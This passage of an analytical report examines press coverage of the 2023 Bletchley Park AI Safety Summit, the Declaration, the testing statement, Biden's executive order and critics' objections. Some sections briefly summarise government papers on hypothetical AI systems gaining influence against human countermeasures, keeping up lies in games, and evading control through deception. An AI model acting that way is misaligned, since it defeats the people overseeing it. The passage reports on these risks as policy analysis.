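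Much of the talk had little to do with those agreements. Sunak said he wanted to bring the entrepreneurial culture of Silicon Valley to Britain, and that founders have to be "comfortable failing". Musk predicted that AI would make paid work unnecessary and warned of humanoid robots that "can chase you anywhere". According to The New European, he had mocked the summit shortly before by posting a cartoon that likened it to a staged wrestling match, in which each country talked about safety while racing to build AI faster than the others.

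The interview was received mostly with scorn. The New Statesman's correspondent joked that it was surprising Sunak, having taken off his jacket, didn't offer to polish Musk's shoes with it. Newsio's *Rishi Sunak wanted to impress Elon Musk as he giggled along* (2023), another piece from Sky News, pointed out how many of Musk's business interests could conflict with British policy, from satellite internet in Gaza to the war in Ukraine, yet found that the prime minister seemed the one anxious to please. Sky's deputy political editor, Sam Coates, called the event one of the "maddest" he had ever covered, and The London Economic reported that insiders were calling it the most extravagant job interview in history. Critics also called Sunak "out of touch" for suggesting that more people should be willing to give up a regular salary. Even Martin, who thought the summit a very good idea, called the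 decision to hold the interview "silly".

The interview also competed with the summit's results for attention. Sunak had just held a press conference where he could present them. A commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* pointed out that he then spent the airtime on Musk, whose prediction about jobs concerned a subject that had barely come up at Bletchley Park. Connected by Data thought the interview had overshadowed everything the summit achieved. CSIS called the conversation a fitting conclusion because, like the summit, it drew attention to long-term risks. Both descriptions fit parts of what Musk said, and newsrooms chose which part to lead with.

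Sunak's interview with Musk happened because of the summit, so stories about it belong in a count of the summit's excess coverage much more clearly than stories about Biden's executive order do. But Musk attracts headlines whatever he talks about, and many of these stories were about Sunak's manners or his career after politics, not the risks of AI.

### Publicity or diplomacy

"Jamboree" was a common word for the summit, even among its supporters. Heale and Martin both used it in articles that praised the event. People who thought the summit was mainly a show could point to the venue, the party slogan behind the prime minister and the evening with Musk. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a comment from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described the result as good optics with less substance and dismissed it as a collection of platitudes. Martin conceded that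 the agreements were thin on detail. He thought "summit" may have been the wrong word, because it makes people expect leaders arguing over a binding text until four in the morning, and this was more of a conference.

Matt Clifford, who had led the preparations with the diplomat Jonathan Black, gave the opposite account on the first day. Computer Weekly reports that he called it "remarkable" to have achieved so much in the ten weeks since the summit was announced. He was referring to China's participation, the 28 countries that signed the Declaration and the plans for two further summits, in South Korea and France. Ten weeks slightly understates the preparation time, because Sunak had announced the summit in June, 21 weeks before it opened. Clifford was in effect counting from the August release, 69 days before the opening, when the government had a date, a place and two people in charge.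 Even 21 weeks is a short time to get so many governments to agree on a text, and Russ Shaw of London Tech Advocates, who did not attend, warned against underestimating how hard it was to get them into one room.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because the publicity may have helped the diplomacy. Martin argues that bureaucracies need deadlines, big technology companies as much as governments. The British government had told the world's press when and where countries would meet to discuss AI, so it would have been embarrassed to end up with nothing, and others found it harder to put off a decision. New Statesman argued that the American announcement of an AI safety institute that same week, which some people saw as a snub to Britain, was a success if the aim was to get other governments to pay more attention to AI.

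A deadline also favours a text that everyone can sign in time, and the easiest way to write one is to leave out disputed points. The deadline may therefore have caused both the speed that Clifford admired and the thin agreements that critics complained about. Julian David, head of the trade association TechUK, praised Britain for bringing China and the United States to the same table, but said the meetings would not be enough if they became "a showpiece every six months".

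## What the summit agreed and how the press framed it

Most of what governments agreed at Bletchley Park concerned "frontier AI", a term the British government had adopted only that September. The term determined which systems the delegates discussed and therefore affected which risks reporters heard about.

### Where the term "frontier AI" came from

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that the government was letting the industry set its agenda. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, found that the phrase was older. The news database Nexis has examples from about 2018, quite a few of them from Chinese sources. In March 2018, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train researchers for "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic articles she found, from 2019, were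 also by Chinese researchers and dealt with healthcare and finance. In these texts "frontier" simply meant advanced.

The association with danger came from a paper that Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, a few of them at OpenAI, published on 6 July 2023. It was about foundation models, which are trained on broad data so that developers can adapt them to many tasks. Anderljung and his co-authors used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that might have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A blog post four days later gave examples, such as designing chemical weapons and evading human control. On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. In September the British government announced that it had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and explained the new name with a definition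 very close to the blog post's. So Stilgoe was wrong about the phrase, but he had a point about its meaning, because the government took that from a group that included OpenAI staff.

By the time of the summit, the definition of frontier AI had changed again. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's main discussion paper for the event, uses the term for general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best existing ones. This definition depends on what a model can do and doesn't mention danger, which was left for the delegates to discuss. That presumably made the term easier to accept for governments that doubted the danger.

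It also meant that the category would change over time. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that the paper often uses as an example, stops being frontier AI once other models have clearly overtaken it, even though it can still do everything it could before. Even the government's own experts had trouble applying the definition. Their paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (UK government, 2023), starts by treating the large models of October 2023 as frontier AI, but later says that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition".

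According to a diagram in the main paper, the summit was meant to cover frontier models and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, but not low-risk narrow systems or foundation models behind the frontier. The government therefore set the scope by type of system rather than type of harm. A chatbot built on GPT-4 that gives biased advice about job applicants is a frontier risk, and the main paper discusses bias at some length. An older, simpler program that rejects the same applicants may do just as much harm, but it and the faulty healthcare algorithm in Harris's speech are probably out of scope. The scope includes risks that grow as models improve, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, but excludes many of the automated decisions that the summit's critics most wanted to discuss.

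### What the government's papers claimed about loss of control

The government published its assessment in three parts in the week before the summit: the main paper, Annex A, which the Government Office for Science wrote, and a report on the security risks of generative AI up to 2025. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the report on generative AI drew partly on intelligence assessments. The main paper and Annex A both carried a notice that they were not government policy.

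The main paper covered harms to society, then misuse, then loss of control, and the government was less confident about each in turn. It thought frontier AI would "almost certainly" keep helping less sophisticated attackers. It was more careful about biological and chemical weapons. Experts disagreed about the size of the risk, and no study had yet checked whether a chatbot helped more than an ordinary web search. The government gave no numerical probability for loss of control.

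The argument about loss of control covers two ways it might happen. In one, people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, until the economy depends on them and taking control back becomes too costly. This could happen without anyone intending it. In the other, AI systems act to gain influence, which requires both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from goals developers did not intend, since many possible goals are easier to reach with less human interference.

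The government saw only early signs of the abilities that could lead to a loss of control. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model set up to favor one opinion, and afterwards they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. Language models could also keep up coherent lies in simple games. But no system could yet copy itself and keep itself running on the internet without help, and the AI agents of the time often got stuck in loops. The government wrote that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely while many others considered it a real possibility, and it called a catastrophe of this kind "hypothetical and hotly disputed". It described a different risk as "overarching", that a loss of trust in AI would deny people its benefits.

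The best-known claim in Annex A is that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. This is a weak claim, because it means only that nobody had shown such a threat to be impossible. The Government Office for Science, which had consulted more than 50 experts, added that many of them considered the likelihood very low and saw few plausible routes to it. A model would have to gain some control over important systems, such as weapons or finance, and then defeat every attempt to stop it.

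The numbers in Annex A are estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, not of how likely a disaster is. AGI is roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, the date by which human-level AI was considered 50 percent likely ranged from 2040 to 2068. The experts consulted for the paper gave dates for a first AGI from 2025 to 2070, and some answered "never". The paper also warns that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it.

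The paper then sets out five scenarios for 2030, including mass unemployment in some sectors, a wave of AI-assisted crime, and a future in which AI disappoints. Only one, in which a company releases what it calls AGI, raises the possibility of existential risk. The government deliberately left out largely favourable scenarios because it wanted to test policies against difficulties, so the set can't be read as a forecast. Part of the critics' case even appears in Annex A, which calls a focus on unpredictable future risks "inefficient" if it comes at the expense of clear near-term ones.

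Two years later, officials were still cautious in how they described loss of control. The House of Lords Library describes its likelihood and impact as uncertain. It also notes that in October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, listed loss of control among potential future threats but said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

### The Declaration clause by clause

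*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) opens with the benefits of AI. Its first two paragraphs cite AI's "enormous global opportunities" and its existing use in housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice.

The Declaration covers present harms next, before it mentions the frontier. The signatories acknowledge "significant risks" in these same areas of daily life. They list issues that need attention, including human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and the danger of manipulated or deceptive content, and affirm that all of them are critically important and urgent. Despite this prominence, present harms get very little follow-up. The clause mainly welcomes work that others are already doing, and the agenda near the end of the document is for frontier risk.

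In the fourth paragraph of the Declaration, the signatories adopt the British definition of frontier AI and extend it to narrow systems that could cause harm. They say the risks may come from intentional misuse or from unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting a system's goals and behaviour to match what people want. They attribute these risks partly to nobody fully understanding what the models can do. They are most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The Declaration's strongest sentence follows: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

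This sentence is less alarming than it sounds, because it describes a possible harm without indicating how likely it is. The Declaration doesn't define "catastrophic", which could mean either a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals or the end of the human species. A government worried about terrorists could sign because of the word "deliberate", and one worried about rogue AI could sign because of "unintentional". The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the text.

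In the second half of the declaration, the signatories resolve to cooperate on frontier risks and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They assign a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of the most powerful systems and encourage them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They also mention the needs of developing countries. Their agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to base national policies on it, though they accept that these policies may differ. They promise to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024.

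None of this is binding. The Declaration sets no safety standard that a model must meet, provides for no inspectors or penalties, and has no deadline except a promise to meet again. A government that signed on 1 November and then did nothing for a year would not have broken any specific promise. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times, once directly before "act". Signatories may classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws, and the text recommends that they keep regulation "pro-innovation and proportionate".

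CSIS sorts the first day's discussions into four subjects: misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI", and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. Delegates were sceptical of models that anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw such a model once a dangerous capability is discovered. They also wanted to define a set of decisions that people should never hand over to an AI system. Existential risk had frightened newspaper readers since the spring, but the published summary described current systems as relatively easy to control and concluded that they "do not present an existential risk".

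### The statement on testing

On the second day, ten of the 28 countries that had agreed the Declaration and a group of AI companies backed a separate statement on testing new models. China, India and Brazil were not part of it. The companies included the large American developers, Musk's xAI and the French firm Mistral.

In this statement the UK Government recorded that the participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that someone outside the company evaluates frontier models developed in their countries. The tests should take place before and after release and cover dangers to national security, safety and society. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing capacity, share results where safe, and work towards common standards.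 Britain's contribution was the AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have its tests ready for the models due the following year.

The statement is more specific than the Declaration, because it names the companies, the kind of test and when the test should happen, but it is no more binding. It doesn't oblige a company to hand over a model by a certain date. It also doesn't specify what happens if a model fails, although the value of testing before release mostly depends on that. A developer could let the institute examine a model, receive a worrying report and release the model anyway without breaking the agreement.

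Descriptions of the agreement became firmer as the news spread. In its press release that day, the UK government announced that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing". The next day, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the German outlet Table.Media, reported that developers had agreed to have new models independently tested before they reached the market. The statement itself supports the claim about testing before release, but it refers to "external" evaluations, not independent ones, and it describes what governments plan and recognize. The German headline suggested a much stronger agreement than the one the participants made.

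### What nine outlets led with

The two documents gave reporters a choice of leads. They could have begun with present harms, the possibility of catastrophe, the list of countries, the testing plan or the lack of anything binding. The week's other events added Harris and Musk. Nine items from British, American and German outlets, one from each, show some of the choices they made:

- Reuters, the international news agency, led with cooperation. James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, named the United States and China in their first sentence. Diplomacy carried the story.
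- The American technology site SiliconANGLE led with the signatories. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) began with the United States, Britain and China and referred only to "potential risks". Diplomacy carried this story too.
- TechRepublic, another American technology site, put the word "landmark" into its headline about a pledge by "global powers". TechRepublic's *UK AI Safety Summit* also quoted the sentence on catastrophic harm, but its headline was about diplomacy.
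- Silicon UK led with the catastrophe clause, under a headline about a "Declaration Of AI's Danger". China was in the headline as well.
- Table.Media led with the testing plan, and its story was about the companies.
- The Associated Press's explainer led with the venue and its codebreakers.
- LBC led with Harris and her measures to limit the risks.
- TIME led with Musk's prediction that AI would make jobs unnecessary.
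- Sky News led with Musk too, or rather with how eager Sunak was to impress him.

This sample is illustrative, and its proportions shouldn't be taken as those of the press as a whole. It leans toward technology sites and includes no national newspapers or Chinese outlets. One item also can't represent an outlet's coverage. TIME, for example, also published a long report on the summit itself.

Even with these limits, it is striking that none of the nine stories centred on extinction. Only Silicon UK came close, by exaggerating. It reported that the signatories had all agreed that AI poses "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The Declaration attributes the potential for catastrophic harm to the most significant capabilities of the most advanced models, not to AI in general, and it doesn't describe humanity as the victim. Silicon UK also called the text the first international declaration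 on AI, but all 193 members of UNESCO had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, as the British government had pointed out in Annex A a week earlier.

None of the four stories about the Declaration led with its clause on present harms, although that clause comes before the one on catastrophe. In this sample, only LBC's report on Harris, whose concerns included bias and disinformation, led with present harms. A vice president's speech criticizing technology companies is easier to turn into a headline than a list of twelve or so principles that nobody at the summit opposed. None of the nine stories led with the lack of binding rules.

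Much of the diplomatic framing was already in the government's own announcement. The opening sentence of the UK government (2023) press release on 1 November referred to "leading AI nations", mentioned the United States and China, and described a "world-first agreement" on the need to work together. The reports from Reuters and SiliconANGLE began similarly but left out "world-first" and the opportunities of AI, which the government had placed alongside the risks. Officials also used the word "landmark", which TechRepublic put in quotation marks. Sunak applied it to the Declaration, the UK Government used it again in the chair's summary, and ministers repeated it in their statement to the UK Parliament on 9 November.

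Reporters could have arrived at this similarity without copying the release, since any competent journalist would have noticed that China and the United States had signed the same text, and news agencies generally begin with what happened and who was involved. But in the terms of framing research, the openings of these reports gave plenty of space to a remedy, international cooperation, and very little to the problem or its cause. Someone who read only the opening paragraphs would have learned that many countries were worried about AI safety, but not what they thought might go wrong.

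Reporters treated the discussion papers differently. The Independent published an explainer on the main paper, titled *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?* (Landi, 2023), on the day of Sunak's speech. It focused on the technology itself, and its headline kept both sides of the government's assessment. A week later, reporters had government action to cover, and the risks became background.

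### How common stories about existential risk are

A sample of nine is too small to show how much of the press's coverage of AI risk is about extinction, but larger studies can show at least the average over a long period. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and used the language model GPT-4o to identify and categorize the negative effects each article mentioned. They found 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported at least one.

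Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of these articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 percent, and risks to legal rights, such as privacy violations and discrimination, in 32.9 percent. An article could count in several categories. The share of articles mentioning existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 percent). Existential risk appeared in only about 3 percent of all 42,853 AI articles that the researchers could retrieve, including those that mentioned no negative effects.

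These percentages are rough. Allaham and colleagues compared the model's sorting with their own on 1,060 examples, and the model scored 0.60 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement. They kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the relevant cases, but some of these also included many cases that belonged elsewhere. The true share of existential risk could therefore be several percentage points higher or lower. It would have to be seven times as large as reported to match the share of societal risks, which seems very unlikely.

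*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study of the same period by the same three researchers, covers 12,385 articles from six countries. It uses a different set of categories, which GPT-4o applied far more accurately, with a score of 0.90. In the British articles, the most common category was misuse by malicious actors, at 38.0 percent, just ahead of social, economic and environmental harm, at 36.8 percent. In the American articles, social, economic and environmental harm came first, at 37.3 percent, and misuse accounted for 31.1 percent. The British press thus paid comparatively more attention to misuse, one of the summit's main subjects, though a single week in November 2023 can hardly explain a difference measured over almost three years.

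The second study is less helpful on extinction because it groups the subject with unreliable chatbots in a category for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. That category accounted for 20 percent of the American articles. Within it, left-leaning outlets tended to write about weak safeguards in products such as ChatGPT, and right-leaning outlets about mass harm or the loss of human control. Both studies used the news database GDELT, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Both also had to exclude paywalled articles, which probably removed much of the coverage in papers such as the Financial Times.

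Neither study gives weekly figures, so it is unclear whether existential risk took up a larger share of the coverage during the summit than usual. Both studies show that it was a minority subject over the whole period, even though it had provided some of the best-known headlines of 2023. A search for "extinction" would therefore miss most reports on the summit that kept to the language of the Declaration, while a search for "AI safety" would find nearly all of them, partly because those words were in the event's name.

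## The Biden executive order and the other announcements of the week

Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order that placed legal duties on some AI companies. Nothing agreed at Bletchley Park would do this. Most of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register require government departments to write guidelines, reports or plans, usually within 45 days to a year. The short part that dealt directly with companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

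### What the order did

Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (its adjustable numbers) and is good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans, who possessed the trained model and how they protected it from theft. They also had to hand over the results of "red-team" tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. Until the government issued its own guidance on testing, these included the results of any tests of whether a model could help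 with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself.

A model is hard to classify under this definition before it has been tested, so Biden also set a temporary threshold based on computing power. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth of that. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second had to report them too. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the main threshold.

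The British definition of frontier AI changes whenever a better model comes out, but the American compute threshold stayed the same unless the Commerce Department changed it. That made the threshold easy to apply, but it was only a rough guide to danger, since a small model can be more harmful than a large one. Section 4.2 of the order required a company to report a worrying test result to the government, but did not make it wait for permission to release the model.

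The testing guidance was to come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that had already published a framework for managing AI risks. It had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the main examples.

The order's sections on present harms were long and mostly addressed to officials. Biden asked for a report on AI and the labour market and a set of best practices for employers. The Labor Department also had to make clear that companies that monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work. On civil rights, he asked for a report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing, guidance on software that screens tenants, and guidance to help people appeal to a human when an automated system denied them benefits. The section on consumers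 was weaker because many of the regulators concerned are independent and fall outside the order's definition of "agency". Biden could only encourage them to use their existing powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy.

Reporters often contrasted the order with the summit. ITPro Today set Sunak's doomsday scenarios against the White House's concern with "tangible problems" such as bias and worker displacement. A newspaper column republished by Today in the Markets likewise said the order focused on current harms. That fairly describes the order's range, but its strongest provisions, the new reporting duties for AI developers, concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the same risks that delegates were about to discuss at Bletchley Park.

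Some critics in Washington found the order too weak, and others found it too strong. In *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, Nover quoted Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, who regretted that the order did not ban harmful uses of AI in federal law enforcement. Brent Skorup of the libertarian Mercatus Center feared that many modest-sized and open-source companies would come under government scrutiny. That seems unlikely at a threshold of 10^26 operations, although the Commerce Department could lower it.

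Nover also pointed out that a president can't make new law by executive order, only direct agencies under existing law. The next president can therefore revoke such an order by signing another. Donald Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, when it had been in force for just under fifteen months. A note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the US Code, lists it as the 59th entry in a list of revocations. In a further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump had his advisers review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

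### Whether Washington chose the date because of the summit

The White House had announced in July that an order was coming, and Biden said in September that he would act in the autumn. News India Times' *White House to unveil sweeping AI executive order next week*, a reprint of a Washington Post report from 25 October, cited four unnamed people who said the administration planned to release it two days before the summit. The White House declined to comment, and the sources warned that the timing could still change. The date was therefore planned, but the report gives no motive for it, and the reporters may have added the comparison with the summit themselves to explain the date.

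The White House appears to have chosen the date of the signing before it settled the text of the order. It sent invitations on 24 October, but Biden and his aides did not finalize the order until 26 October, in a meeting that ran for 70 minutes instead of 30, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). The date evidently mattered to someone, though the reason may have been only the president's schedule.

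A Politico article of 1 November, which the campaign group Tech Oversight Project reprinted as *FLASHBACK* (2024), gives a better clue to the motive. Harris's aides told Politico that she "doesn't like to come empty handed" on foreign trips, and several officials said she had pressed for a finished order that she could tout. One recalled her asking for a timeline in June, after the White House had announced the order, but the Washington Post dates that announcement to July, so the official's memory was a little off. The British government did not publish the summit's dates until late August, so if Harris was pushing in June, she was probably asking for speed and not for a particular day. The officials also had an obvious interest in making her look influential.

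The evidence of deliberate timing is stronger for the other American announcement, the US AI Safety Institute. In Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), a British official said that Washington had told London of its plans months before and that the two sides had planned for the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the policy announcements. Both governments wanted to play down any tension, so these accounts are not neutral. Still, a British official had little reason to invent advance knowledge of a rival institute, since it made Sunak look slightly hurried in boasting of the "world's first" such body six days before the American announcement.

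Downing Street said publicly that it was delighted. When Politico asked Sunak whether the order had stolen his thunder, he replied "I think actually the opposite" and said he was pleased that the Americans had used the occasion of the summit. A Number 10 source told the Press Association, the British news agency, that it was "all part of it", according to LBC's *Vice president Harris sets out measures* (2023). A source in the technology department was more candid, telling Reuters that an American "policy blitz" timed for the summit was not necessarily a bad thing, but that the British would prefer guests not to leave early (MacAskill and Coulter, *US Vice President Harris calls for action*, 2023).

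The Americans probably timed at least some of their announcements for the summit, with the knowledge of the British. None of these officials said that Biden had picked 30 October because of the summit or that he wanted to spoil it. Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, a London think tank, said in the BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety* that the order mentioned the summit under a heading about American leadership abroad, but the order's section on that subject doesn't name the summit. He may have been thinking of one of the White House's summaries.

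### Harris's speech and the American institute

Kamala Harris spoke at the US Embassy in London on the afternoon of 1 November, while the summit was in its first day fifty miles to the north. About 250 guests attended, including the former prime minister Theresa May. Bloomberg reported that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention, and that her team was pleased with how much she got.

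Her main argument concerned the word "existential". In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) granted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity, then applied the word to people whom AI had already harmed. Besides the old man who loses his healthcare plan, she described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether each case was not existential for the person or their family. Finally, she thought a flood of disinformation could threaten democracy in the same way. She concluded that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

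This changes the meaning of "existential" from the loss of humanity or its future to how completely a harm can wreck a single life. She didn't compare the two in size or likelihood, so one can accept everything she said about the young father and still think that extinction deserves priority. But she was objecting to the view that catastrophe should take up nearly all of governments' attention, not asking her audience to rank the two harms. According to a background note that her office gave to reporters, reproduced by Bilbassy-Charters, she often asked "existential to whom?" and believed that governments could and must deal with both.

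Matt Clifford, Sunak's adviser, answered Harris the same day at Bletchley Park. He told reporters that people overstated the difference between short-term and long-term risks, since companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than the current ones. His reply was about timing and didn't address Harris's complaint, which was about harms from much simpler systems.

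The most concrete news in the speech was the US AI Safety Institute, which Harris said would create rigorous standards for testing whether AI models are safe for public use. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, announced it at the summit the same day and told delegates that countries had to cooperate but "we will compete as nations". The American institute was to share information and collaborate on research with its British counterpart. Politico questioned how this would work, given that most leading companies were American and Washington was nervous about national security. The British then relied on companies to let them examine models voluntarily, whereas the Americans could now demand test results.

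Harris also announced that 30 countries had joined an American commitment on the responsible military use of AI and that ten foundations had promised an initial $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. She mentioned the summit in one sentence, saying she would attend it the next day, and then said she would speak "more broadly" about the principles that guided America's work on AI.

### The G7 code and the UN advisory body

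The two other international announcements had less to do with the summit and usually got a sentence or two in stories about something else. The G7's code of conduct was an 11-point plan for AI companies. GZERO Media's *Everybody wants to regulate AI* noted that G7 members agreed on it the same day that Biden signed his order. Semafor's *Biden to sign sweeping artificial intelligence order* had mentioned it the day before as an example of the international cooperation the White House wanted, just ahead of Harris's trip to Britain. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an article on the summit, listed the launch of the UN's advisory body along with the order as part of "a busy couple of weeks in AI". Such lists probably helped create the impression that governments everywhere were suddenly acting on AI.

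### How the press connected the order and the summit

American outlets generally treated Biden's order as the main story and the summit as an event later in the week. Michigan Public (2023), a public radio station, led with the order and added that it came "just days ahead" of a major summit, which it placed in London. When Harris gave her speech, NY1's *VP Harris delivers remarks on AI in the U.K* (2023) also began with the order before turning to her visit. Some American stories were about the summit itself. A Courthouse News report put the order and the speech after the Declaration, and AP's *Harris will attend an AI summit at a UK estate* (2023) previewed her trip in late October, with the coming order in its first sentence.

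British outlets were more interested in what the order meant for Sunak. The BBC's report on it had a section headed "Does this undermine the UK gathering?" LBC reported that Harris's speech and the order might both overshadow the summit. The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023) dismissed her speech as 14 minutes of "waffle".

Stories that mentioned both the executive order and the summit are easy to find in either country, but that is little evidence of how common they were. A search for such stories leaves out the reports that covered only one of the two events. By the following week, journalists were conflating them. Axios' *The post-UK AI summit world* (2023) described leaders who wanted to move "in unison" while unveiling "competing measures", and it listed companies such as OpenAI and Meta among the signatories of the international declaration, although only governments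 had agreed to it.

### Whether the United States upstaged the summit

Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing insensitive, since Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain was in the lead. Some British executives and lawmakers also suspected that Washington wanted to overshadow the event. Harris had invited several research groups to a closed meeting at the US embassy on the first day, so some delegates might have had to leave Bletchley Park early. Sachin Dev Duggal, who founded the London company Builder.ai, said this undermined the summit's focus. Politico, an American outlet, opened its article with "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss". MoneyWeek's *The jury's out on the AI summit at Bletchley Park* judged that Washington's push for leadership had overshadowed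 the summit.

The critics were largely right about authority. Biden and Harris were open about their aims at the signing. In *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris* (Biden and Harris, 2023), Harris said that America could build global consensus on AI "in a way that no other country can", and her office's background note promised that she would "re-assert US global leadership". The United States also had most of the important companies, and Bloomberg noted that British AI firms had attracted less than a tenth as much investment as American ones in the previous year. Biden could bind those companies by executive order, which Sunak could not, although Trump later revoked the order.

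The summit lost attention only if the order and the speech pushed stories about it out of the news, or at least down the page. This may have happened on 1 November, when Harris's speech competed with the Declaration for headlines that afternoon. But the law firm Linklaters, in *Global AI summit prompts flurry of activity on AI safety*, described the order as the most striking example of the momentum that the summit had created. That probably gives the summit too much credit, because the White House had been working on the order for months and had its own reasons to issue one. Nover wrote that Biden stole some of Sunak's thunder, but also that the summit "grabbed headlines".

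The idea that each event gave journalists a reason to report the other fits the coverage better than the idea that one crowded out the other. The order made news in Britain partly because it raised a question about the prime minister's summit, and the suspicion of a snub led to further articles that mentioned Sunak, Harris and Bletchley Park. The summit probably benefited more in the United States. If Biden had signed his order in September and said nothing during the week of the summit, American newsrooms would still have covered the order, but a station like Michigan Public would have had much less reason to report on the summit.

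## Critics of the summit and their share of the coverage

From 24 August, critics of the summit knew when reporters from all over the world would be covering it. A known date helps opponents as well as hosts, because newsrooms run previews and the reporters writing them need to quote someone who disagrees with the government. Campaigners who have a document and a spokesperson ready on the right morning can get into stories that nobody would have written in another week. Unexpected news is much harder to use: when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May, a coalition of a hundred organizations could hardly have agreed on a text before the story was over.

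### The open letter and its organizers' log

On Monday 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak that called the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC, the federation of British unions) and the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories named in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) include Amnesty International, Mozilla, the American union federation AFL-CIO and the AI Now Institute.

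The signatories complained that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI. They called it a closed event, too concerned with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples of present harms were people being fired by an algorithm, treated unfairly when applying for a loan because of their postcode, or subjected to biometric surveillance. They argued that dealing with these harms would lay the foundations for managing future dangers, which they did not dismiss.

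They also accused the government of being "selective" about civil society, which is more accurate than saying that it shut everyone out, since the AI Now Institute signed the letter and its executive director, Amba Kak, spoke at the summit. Matt Clifford had said earlier in October that only 100 people could come because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The government was using the venue that had earned it so much friendly coverage as an excuse for the short guest list. But the size of the house doesn't explain how the government divided the places. Hannah O'Rourke, a Labour-aligned campaigner, put the number of corporations at 40 in Progress' *Sunak’s AI Safety Summit*, and pointed out that the civil society groups there were tiny by comparison.

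The organizers used the same methods as the government's press office. They gave the story to the Financial Times first. Their press release included quotations that reporters could use without calling anyone, such as Kate Bell of the TUC saying that "tech bros and politicians" shouldn't be the only ones to shape AI. The TUC published almost the same text under its own name and moved itself to the front of the list of coordinators. All three groups were due to speak at a conference in London the next day.

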